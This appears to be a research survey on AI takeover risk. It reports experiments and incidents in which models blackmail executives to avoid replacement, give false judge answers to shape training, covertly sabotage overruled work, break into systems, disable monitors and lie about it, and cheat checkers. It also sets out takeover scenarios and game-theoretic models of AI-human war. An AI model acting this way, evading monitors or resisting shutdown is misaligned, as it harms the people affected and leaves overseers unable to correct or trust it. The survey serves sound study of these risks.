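| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one model leaked anything, in a single run. The reasons for blackmail seem to have differed between models. GPT-4.1 blackmailed only when it had a goal to protect, while Claude Opus 4 usually did so even when told that its replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation and how much from faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. Even when directly instructed not to use personal affairs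 as leverage, Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail 37% of the time, down from 96%.

Claude Opus 4 leaked documents whichever of eight goals it had, including pairs of opposites, though the rate ranged from 2% for putting ethical principles first to 84% for individual autonomy. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, except that the researchers had supplied the goals.

The rates are weak evidence of how often models would do such things in real use. The researchers repeatedly revised the scenarios to make two Claude models misbehave, and they wrote the emails to imply that honest persuasion had failed and that nobody else could step in. When models had an ethical way to reach their goals, they preferred it. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team saying the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers. Still, no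 act in the tests was so serious that models reliably refused it. In a scenario that Anthropic calls extremely contrived, a model could stop help from reaching the executive in a fatal emergency. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94% of runs and Claude Opus 4 in 65%, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in almost none.

To check whether the models were just playing along with an obvious test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said it was a test. This is evidence that the models weren't just playing along, but only if the model's written reasoning reflects what drove its behaviour, which Anthropic doubts.

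Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail differently. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools, so acting as an agent in charge of an inbox was unfamiliar to it. They think it took the scenario for the beginning of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in such stories often do. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The blackmail would harm the executive either way, but if they are right, the model was playing a role, and its behavior is little evidence of what it would want in other settings.

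A later experiment by Lynch and colleagues comes closer to testing values that nobody had assigned. They gave models 18 transcripts in which an AI had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether the AI had complied. The correct answer was always "no". When told that developers would use each "no" to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview falsely answered "yes" in 86% of calls. The rate was 17% when it was told instead that developers would train against each "yes". For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74% and 3%.

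Nothing else in the prompt had changed, so the stated effect on future models must have influenced the answers. Even with an explicit option to decline, some Claude judges gave the false answer in 4% to 27% of calls. Judges from other companies lied much less (1% to 14% in the original version), but the researchers had chosen transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to care about. A stricter definition of compliance cut Claude Mythos Preview's rate from 86% to 7%, mostly because the model began refusing to answer.

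Many people would share these models' objection to mass surveillance, but a developer who relied on one of them as a judge would train the next model on false reports.

In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, managers at an AI lab overruled an agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs combined, though each of those ten intervened openly without permission at least twice. Gemini 3.1 Pro also remarked most often that it might be in a test, so its rate may not reliably predict its behaviour in a real lab.

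A model that seeks reward has a much narrower motive, because it may care only about a good grade. Højmark and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 sided more with its grader on coding style as training went on, and they ran the same comparison on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Early in training, the two copies behaved much alike. Late in training, the model's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted.

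This makes good behaviour in tests harder to interpret, since a model may keep its promises only because it thinks someone is grading its honesty. But the experiment does not show whether the model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal from being trained away. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, though the difference between them is the most important one for the takeover argument.

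### Agents on real systems

Experiments built to provoke misbehaviour cannot show that AI systems misbehave unprovoked. In 2026, however, AI agents misbehaved on real computer systems without any researcher trying to make them.

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. Agents that should have had no internet access gained it and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind this: cheating to earn reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

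The agents were looking for answers to their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it, so many kept trying to break in, without gaining anything. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information that might help the group. The agents coordinated poorly, disrupting one another's work and ignoring requests to pause.

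Two smaller cases from October are harder to interpret. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), one agent turned off safety alerts after someone told it not to send messages on a workplace chat app. Another removed its own monitor while copying code, then told a programmer that it had not. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. Excessive zeal could explain why the first agent turned off the alerts, but it does not easily explain why the second lied about removing its monitor.

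OpenAI had begun to publish such cases systematically in September. The first six came from training or evaluation and included attempts to hide mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). OpenAI disclosed another four in October. It rated two of these critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they occurred (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

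Other companies' models have done similar things. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Less dramatic cheating is more common. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by the AI evaluation organisation METR, mentions more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating.

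These cases show that agents will break rules and sometimes lie about it even when nobody has designed a dilemma to provoke them. They don't show how often this happens, because a list of incidents leaves out the tasks that went normally. The most serious break-ins also happened during hacking tests, where the task was to get past computer security.

### How easily values change

An agent whose values changed with every new situation could hardly carry out a long plan. The values of today's AI systems do seem to change fairly easily, both for the worse and for the better.

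During the Hugging Face incident, one agent paused because it recognised that running code on the company's system was unauthorised. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents would probably not have found the others' messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the group may have emboldened agents that were already misbehaving rather than corrupted honest ones.

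The technology site tbreak describes a case study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library of results. After they had solved 37 problems honestly, one agent found a way to fool the automatic checker. The trick spread through the library and helped clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by exposing fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Agents evidently reacted in opposite ways to the same cheat, so it is hard to say that the group as a whole acquired a new value.

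A model that learns to cheat during training can also start to misbehave in other ways. Failure First's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* summarises work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that models that learned to cheat in a company's real training environments also cooperated with malicious users and pretended to agree with their developers' aims. Betley and colleagues had earlier produced broad misalignment by training a model on deliberately insecure code. MacDiarmid's result is more worrying in one respect, because any developer who sets a flawed reward could cause such misalignment by accident.

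Good behaviour can also spread to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the gains from such documents lasted through further reinforcement learning.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios that closely resembled the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A developer who saw only the blackmail score would have thought the training had solved the problem.

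Even the better methods have limits. Models trained on the constitution still answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, so they had not fully taken on the intended character. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

### From broken rules to a wish for power

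None of these experiments or incidents establishes that an AI system has the kind of goal described in most takeover scenarios. In those scenarios, AI systems pursue a goal they cannot achieve while people remain in charge, and they work towards it secretly for a long time, across many tasks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. The models that tried blackmail were sometimes protecting a goal their instructions had given them, but many also tried it when they had no such goal and only faced replacement. Anthropic could not establish that a desire to survive was the cause. Even if it was, avoiding replacement in one experiment does not establish a lasting desire for power.

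The Claude judges come closest, since they gave false answers to influence what later AI systems would be like. But each did so within a single reply, with the consequences laid out explicitly in the prompt, which falls far short of forming a plan and keeping to it for a year.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes present misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent", but increasingly resembling a set of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode, roughly its current task, so it has little reason to make plans that pay off after the task ends. Related motives could have longer horizons, and Redwood Research describes ways they might lead to human disempowerment, though it calls the analysis inherently speculative.

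Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argues that models which get round their restrictions to complete a task are already showing early forms of instrumental convergence, which he calls the most classic alignment failure. The behavior of the Hugging Face agents supports his point about the means. They gathered access, information and allies, which would be just as useful for a much larger goal, only to get a test answer. A far more capable agent could do enormous damage in the same way without any wish to rule. Most takeover scenarios, however, depend on an agent with a larger goal, and the incidents don't show how often training will produce one.

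The lack of evidence for such goals offers little reassurance. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that shares its developers' aims and a model whose only goal is a good grade can look identical while a grader is watching. A model with a hidden long-term goal would also have a reason to pass its tests, so a clean result will become less reassuring as models get better at recognising tests.

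## Takeover by AI systems that share one set of goals

A takeover is simplest to analyse when all the AI systems involved want the same outcome, because they have no disputes to settle among themselves and the question is whether together they could defeat humanity. To do so, many copies must share a goal that sets them against people, coordinate without anyone noticing in time to stop them, and gain control of physical industry. To kill everyone, they must also be able to keep themselves running without human labour.

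### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that AI could defeat all of humanity combined without being cleverer than people or inventing anything exotic. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, then estimates how many copies its developer could run. Training such a system takes vastly more computing than running it. Adapting figures from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each running copy:

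10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work

The computers that trained the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thinks their numbers could quickly reach billions, whereas people take about twenty years to raise a new worker.

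One reader objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the copies. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it had worked, and that computing keeps getting cheaper.

Switching off the servers might not stop a takeover. Karnofsky expects that by then people would have put AI systems to work throughout the economy, possibly in charge of robots and weapons, because doing so was profitable. Hostile systems would mostly behave well until they could win together, much as people on the brink of a revolution avoid isolated, hopeless attacks. They would need a place to run where people couldn't shut them down, and he thinks such a large population of AIs would find one. Keeping the number of AIs low might not help, because a single escaped system could then use the large amount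 of spare computing power to run copies of itself.

The arithmetic makes 300 million AI remote workers plausible, but it doesn't show that they would work together to overthrow humanity. Karnofsky assumes that they would, because he wants to know whether they could succeed.

### The Sable story

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a story about how a single AI might kill everyone. According to SuperSummary's guide to the book, a company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable, which has a humanlike long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on. One night the company sets it to work on hard mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Within about an hour, Sable is reasoning in a form that Galvanic's monitors cannot follow, and it recognises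 that it could achieve more without its constraints. It plants its plan in the version that Galvanic later sells. Copies on customers' networks start working together, and one ends up running unmonitored.

At this point Sable still needs people to maintain its data centres, so it does not kill everyone. It also faces the same alignment problem as its makers, because it cannot be sure that a smarter successor would keep its goals, so it does not make itself superintelligent either. Instead it causes a pandemic, and people turn to its copies for treatment. Six months later a tenth of the world's population is dead. The survivors devote the world's AI chips to running Sable's copies and let robots fill the empty jobs.

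Three years after the night of mathematics, Sable understands its own workings well enough to redesign itself without changing its goals. It quickly becomes superintelligent and no longer needs anyone. It probably kills the remaining people deliberately, but they might instead die from the side effects of its industry, which heats the Earth until the oceans boil.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer this story as a prediction. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Part II*, they accept that any one path is unlikely, but argue that the outcome can be easier to predict because many paths lead to it. In the book, they compare this to playing against the chess program Stockfish, where anyone can foresee losing without being able to foresee the program's moves. The comparison fits the end of the story better than the beginning, because for most of those three years Sable is not superintelligent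 and depends on people who could, in principle, find it and shut it down.

In *Book Review* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander objects that Sable's ability to become much smarter by using more machines is a *deus ex machina*. It turns a world of many competing, gradually improving AIs into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect and more moderate writers doubt. Alexander prefers *AI 2027*, a scenario he worked on, in which an AI gradually becomes misaligned during internal testing, its developer releases it for the usual reasons, and people hand it control of the economy bit by bit because doing so makes economic sense.

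AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that a retelling of the story leaves out Sable's long-term memory and its gains from extra machines because more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. But these omissions make the AI's coordination harder to believe. A single mind spread over many machines can keep to one plan fairly easily, whereas separate copies without lasting memory would have to keep finding one another and agreeing on what to do.

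### Two AIs that rule together

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a takeover by two systems. In the scenario, a social taboo prevents highly general AIs from affecting anyone who has not consented, so companies keep them in special facilities. Narrower systems operate freely because most people believe they have no goals of their own. One of these, which runs a social media service, has picked up a desire to survive from imitating people. It obtains a copy of a general AI. At its request, the general AI takes over the internet and makes the social media system equally intelligent.

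The two systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. More than a few percent of people, but less than half, accept them as a government, and a global war follows between those people and everyone else. A large part of humanity dies, and the AIs' side wins. The survivors lead pleasant, entertaining lives under AI rule. Meanwhile, the AIs build a robot economy that does not need people. The survivors do not notice because they no longer have the power to investigate. The AIs then use all organic life, including the remaining humans, as fuel and building material.

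Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. They never explain why the general AI does what the other system asks, or why the two never come into conflict once they are in power. The last step also requires the rulers to give human lives almost no weight and to have a use for the land, energy or matter that people take up. Human labour becoming unnecessary is not enough, since people do not usually kill everyone whose work they no longer need.

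| What must be true | Karnofsky's argument | The Sable story | Critch and Tsimerman's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies or systems share a goal | He assumes it from the start | Sable passes its plan on to later versions | One AI simply does what the other asks |
| They coordinate undetected | They behave well until they can win together | Monitors cannot follow Sable's reasoning | They need secrecy only until they announce their rule |
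| They control physical industry | People deploy them throughout the economy | People hand over control during a pandemic | They seize robots, and human allies help them win a war |
| They survive without human labour | Defeat does not require it, since people could be contained | Robots replace the dead, and later the living | They build a robot economy after the war |

### Why copies might not act as one

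Two copies of a model have the same parameters but may not have the same goal. If the model's goal is for the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, all its copies can work towards that together. But if its goal is a high score on its own task, each copy has a different goal, and one may gain nothing by helping another. The reward-seeking that researchers have found in current models looks more like the second case.

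Experience with groups of real agents is mixed. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems helped one another but coordinated poorly. Future systems may coordinate far better, but to take over they would have to do so for months or years while people tried to catch them. Karnofsky thinks there is at least a reasonably high chance that AIs made in very similar ways would have many goals in common, but he says the question has no clear answer.

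Detection can be too slow to be a strong safeguard. Two critical incidents at OpenAI came to light only months after they happened, even though the agents involved were far less capable than Sable. But a delay of a few months would be fatal only if the AIs could do something irreversible in that time, which depends largely on what they can do in the physical world.

### What AI still needs people for

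In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes the milestone of an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely if every human died. It would have to run power plants, repair machines, mine raw materials and make new chips. She thinks AI could plausibly reach this point within five to ten years.

*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* is a debate between Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra thinks there is a more than even chance that AI will no longer need humans within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

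Lee and Cotra disagree partly about robots. Lee argues that robot hands are much less capable than human ones and that robots break down too often. He recalls a small delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still hasn't, though its maker has grown a great deal. Cotra thinks software limits robots more than hardware does, so progress in AI would make even today's hardware much more useful.

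Lee also objects that much industrial knowledge isn't in any textbook. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and manuals behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial motive to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could recover the rest by trial and error. Her reply is more convincing for chip factories, where automation could be extremely profitable, than for the thousands of minor suppliers those factories depend on. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where a robot can do 99% of the job but somebody still has to be there for the remaining 1%.

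Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on the work of tens of millions of people, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running. But an AI might not have to wait until it could replace all of those workers before killing everyone, because existing chips would keep working for some time while it built the rest of what it needed. It would risk running out of spare parts before it could fix every breakdown.

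AI's dependence on people is a much better argument against early extinction than against takeover, because a ruler can depend on its subjects. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace people, with people wearing cameras and earpieces and following its instructions. But he doubts people would put up with it. Cotra points out that if AI ever needed only a few thousand people, it could rely on volunteers or coerced workers.

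### How much thinking can speed up

A very intelligent AI might try to shorten the time it depends on people by inventing better machines, but it would have to wait for the results of experiments. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this limit with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

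Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a good thinker needs fewer experiments, can run more of them at once, and can find quicker ones. Einstein's theory of general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit years before astronomers tested the theory during the eclipse of 1919. They also cite the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take fifteen years but finished two years early. That gain is small compared with their story, in which a superintelligence develops an entirely new kind of manufacturing in about a week. The examples show that intelligence can reduce the delays that physical limits impose on research, but they don't show by how much.

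### Early failures and rival AIs

A takeover attempt might fail, or a weaker AI might cause an obvious disaster. People could then respond before a more capable system attempted a takeover. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that revolutions often have them and still break out quickly once the rebels see a chance of winning. One reader replied that people can also start fighting quickly once they see a threat, and that almost everyone would have reason to fight against AI.

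In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would probably misread a warning shot. A disaster caused by a weak AI would not clearly show that superintelligence is dangerous, and companies could blame the person who misused the system or say that a smarter model would have behaved better. NASA's engineers could work out what had probably caused the Apollo 1 fire because they understood every component, they write, whereas AI developers can retrain a model that misbehaves but cannot trace the fault in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a small disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough people in government were ready to push for one.

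The claim that no warnings would come has become harder to defend. *Preparing for a warning shot*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it looks weaker now that AI abilities are known to be uneven and progress may be slow. The break-ins of 2026 are also evidence against it, because they were public, unplanned, and carried out by systems far too weak to take over. It is still uncertain whether people will act on such warnings.

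Rival AIs might also stop a takeover if they had reason to oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* that a slight lead could be decisive. They compare it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.98 more but explodes if each produces 1.02. After a hundred generations, 1,000 neutrons would become about 130 in the first case and 7,200 in the second. They believe AI has a similar threshold but admit that it may not. If it doesn't, they say, a group of AIs could carry out the same plan as one. That is true if the group agrees to exclude people, but their argument doesn't show that rivals would agree.

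### Fast and slow takeovers

A takeover could be fast if AI systems improved one another's software in a rapid feedback loop. Computing power might limit the loop, because AI research needs large experiments. But Forethought's rough research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that there is a good chance it wouldn't. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their story about Sable as especially slow. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say that Galvanic could plausibly have told Sable to improve itself and got a superintelligence straight away.

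If an AI gained power quickly, it would be harder for people to respond and for rivals to catch up. But software can improve much faster than anyone can build mines and factories, so the AI would probably still depend on human labour at first. Unless it very soon invented a way to replace that labour, it would have to rule or deceive people until it no longer needed them.

If AI gained power slowly, people would have more warnings and more chances to change course. They would also have more time to build the robots and automated factories that a takeover requires. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said he expects enormous pressure to build these, because whoever first builds a robot economy run by superintelligent AI would gain huge economic and military advantages. By default he expects AI takeover and human extinction to follow, because the AI could pursue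 its goals better without people. So a slow takeover needs less secrecy and less invention than Sable's, but it needs people to keep handing over control despite any warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, arguing that extra time helps only if people use it to change course.

Even if AI systems could take over, it would take a separate argument to show that humanity would go extinct. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that evidence for one step, such as an AI escaping control, does not establish the next. People live in many places and can adapt, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, AI safety advocates widely agree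 that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but they agree less about whether this would lead to extinction.

Gradual delegation to AI could disempower people permanently without a massacre. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this would happen only if people also lost every realistic way to take their authority back, such as overruling or replacing the systems that decide. Taking it back becomes harder as AI needs fewer people to keep it running, because workers it no longer needs cannot put pressure on it by refusing to work. Cotra would like someone to work out how many people AI production depends on today and track how quickly that number falls.

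## Why a dispute between AI and humanity might become a war

Most disputes between armed rivals end without a war, because fighting destroys things that both sides value. Even if AI and humanity have conflicting goals, then, anyone who predicts a war between them has to explain why the two sides would fail to make a deal.

The political scientist Fearon posed this problem for wars between states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's approach to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He argues that the two sides might disagree about who would win, that the balance of power might shift too quickly, and that they might lack shared limits on how to fight. The AI side could fight without a government, as a swarm of identical copies, a large company run by AIs or scattered guerrillas, and Goldstein points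 out that most wars today are already civil wars.

### The deal that both sides prefer

Suppose that A and B dispute resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and the winner takes whatever survives, but the war destroys a share *d*. On average, fighting gives A *p*(1 − *d*) and gives B (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The bargaining range is then:

*p*(1 − *d*) ≤ A's share ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

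If each side is equally likely to win and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, a peaceful settlement can give A any share from 0.4 to 0.6. If A has a 90% chance of winning, the range is 0.72 to 0.92. The width of the range is always *d*, the share of resources that war would destroy, because the two sides keep that share by not fighting. Unequal strength therefore gives the stronger side a better deal but doesn't cause war by itself.

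This result assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over and that neither likes to gamble. Fearon thinks indivisible stakes are rarely the real obstacle, because rivals can pay each other, link one issue to another or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. The assumption about gambling may be less safe for AI. If a system valued half the world's resources much less than half as much as all of them, it could prefer a 50% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half. Fearon compares a leader with such preferences to a compulsive gambler and suggests Hitler as a possible example.

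### Disagreement about who would win

The range can disappear if both sides are too optimistic. Suppose an AI believes that it would win with probability *a*, while humans put its chance at *b*. The AI will demand at least *a*(1 − *d*), and humans will offer at most 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*). No deal satisfies both when:

*a* − *b* > *d* / (1 − *d*)

If war would destroy a fifth of the resources, a deal is possible as long as the AI's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate by no more than 25 percentage points. An AI that put its chance at 70% would demand at least 56% of the resources, but humans who put the AI's chance at 40% would offer at most 52%. A more destructive war leaves more room for disagreement. If both sides expected war to destroy half of the resources, the limit would be 100 points, so no disagreement about the odds could rule out every deal.

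Goldstein expects large disagreements about the odds because an AI's military strength would be hard to estimate. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory, there have been no wars between humans and AI to learn from, and much of the fighting might be over information and networks rather than territory. The two sides could still agree about the odds if the outcome were equally hard for both to predict, but Goldstein answers that AIs and people may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and that many people may assume AIs will always be docile. People who were certain of winning would put *b* at 0. In the example above, no offer would then be acceptable to both sides if the AI put its own chance of winning above one in four.

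Fearon argues that the two sides may fail to correct such mistakes by sharing what they know, because each has a reason to bluff or to hide its strengths. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan couldn't easily correct the Russians' mistake, because they would not have believed a boast, and explaining the war plan might have ruined it. An AI whose strength depended on an undiscovered flaw in human computer systems would have the same difficulty, because people could repair the flaw once the AI revealed it.

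Goldstein recommends war games, better tests of AI abilities and more research into how models work. These would help most before any dispute arose, since an AI that expected one might deliberately perform badly. But Fearon suggests that the difficulty of judging a complicated situation may cause more mistakes about who would win than secrecy does. He knows of no clear case in which leaders became less confident of victory because an opponent refused to back down, as rational leaders should if the opponent might know something they don't.

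### Power that shifts quickly

Two sides that agree on the odds of winning a war can still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose humans and AI have to divide resources worth 1 now and another 1 later. Humans would win a war now with probability 0.8, but a war later with probability only 0.2. A war now would settle who gets both sets of resources and destroy a fifth of each.

Humans fight now: 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28

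Humans keep the peace: at most 1 + (0.2 × 0.8) = 1.16

The second figure assumes that the AI gives humans everything in the first round and then, once it is stronger, only what they could expect to get from a war. Even this offer is worse for humans than fighting now.

A deal that gave humans 0.7 in each round would be better for both sides than an early war. Humans would get 1.4, and the AI would get 0.6 instead of the 0.32 it could expect from war. But when the second round came, the AI would have no reason to give 0.7 to people who would settle for 0.16. This is a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even if neither side misunderstands the other. As Fearon points out, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect the other side to attack. The rising side may foresee this and attack first.

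A loss of power doesn't always make war the better choice. In this example, concessions in the first round can make up for the humans' decline as long as their later chance of winning is at least 0.35. Goldstein doesn't estimate how far the balance of power might actually shift, but he expects AI to keep improving as developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities might appear suddenly, and AI systems might speed up progress by improving one another. Sudden changes are more dangerous than gradual ones because rivals can renegotiate while a gradual change is happening.

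There is clearer historical evidence that shifting power contributes to war than that it is enough to cause one. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but doubts that fear of Russia's growing strength was enough to make Germany fight in 1914. Because people build AI, they could also limit its growth, an option Germany didn't have with Russia. Goldstein suggests limiting how quickly AI improves and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. An AI might accept such limits, since in Fearon's model a rising power can have a reason to restrain its own growth to avoid an attack.

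Some deals would shift the balance of power. An AI that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in every later dispute, as would people if they agreed to let it improve itself. Fearon's example is the Soviet demand in 1939 for some tiny Finnish islands, which Finland refused partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power. However, Fearon finds that this kind of problem leads to war only when the smallest possible concession sharply changes the odds of winning. If people could put off-switches on a few copies of the AI at a time, or approve one small improvement after another, the two sides might adjust the deal as they went.

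### Wars without agreed limits

Goldstein's third cause concerns how a war would escalate. He supposes that each side can fight either a limited war (sparing cities, for example) or a total war.

| | Humans fight a limited war | Humans fight a total war |
|---|---|---|
| AI fights a limited war | 0.4 each | AI 0, humans 0.3 |
| AI fights a total war | AI 0.3, humans 0 | 0.1 each |

Both sides do best if both limit their attacks, but a side that does so alone gets its worst outcome. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If the AI thinks that humans will limit their attacks with probability *s*, limiting its own is worth 0.4*s* to it on average, and waging total war is worth 0.1 + 0.2*s*. It should therefore limit its attacks only if it thinks humans are more likely than not to do the same.

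The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can coordinate without communicating by using focal points, options that stand out to everyone. For example, when players who can't communicate win a prize for choosing the same positive number, they tend to choose 1. In war, coastlines can serve as focal points for limiting the fighting, as can the distinctions between nuclear and conventional weapons and between soldiers and civilians. Such limits work best when each side could suffer the same kind of loss. AIs may have no civilians or cities, and biological weapons might not affect them, so people might have no equivalent loss to threaten in return. People might also be unable to attack AI data centres without killing people who live nearby.

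Goldstein suggests creating the missing symmetry. People could give AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or publish a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster they would destroy if AIs attacked that city. Fearon doubts that stag hunts cause many wars, since two sides that both prefer restraint could talk to each other. Talking might not be enough with Goldstein's payoffs, though, because a side that planned a total war would do better if its opponent showed restraint (0.3 instead of 0.1), so it too would promise to limit its attacks.

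The lack of limits would probably do more to make a war deadly than to cause one. In Goldstein's table, a limited war leaves 0.8 of the resources and a total war leaves 0.2. If both sides had even odds of winning and expected a total war, the range of acceptable deals would widen from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. They would have a much stronger reason to settle, but far more people would die if they failed to reach a deal.

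### Whether trade could keep the peace

The bargaining model treats the resources as fixed, so peace can at most preserve them. Trade creates more, which is one reason to think that AI and humanity would be better off trading than fighting. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, agree that trade could prevent a war but argue that current law would stop it from doing so.

Salib and Goldstein start with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can attack or leave the other alone. Each side's payoff is 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is therefore better whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, but chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

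Their numbers are based on the assumption that striking first is a large advantage. In Fearon's model, if war would destroy a fifth of the resources, no peaceful division is stable when striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that an advantage of this size has often caused wars between states. Even in July 1914, when leaders put great weight on striking first, they didn't conclude that this alone made peace impossible. A dispute over switching off an AI could be different, because a surprise shutdown or a successful escape might settle it at once.

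In Salib and Goldstein's account, the law gives both sides a reason to attack. An AI is its developer's property, so the company is allowed to shut it down or retrain it if its goals differ from the company's. If the AI resisted, the police and perhaps the army would take the company's side. The company gets all the benefit of replacing the AI, but everyone shares the risk that it will retaliate. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

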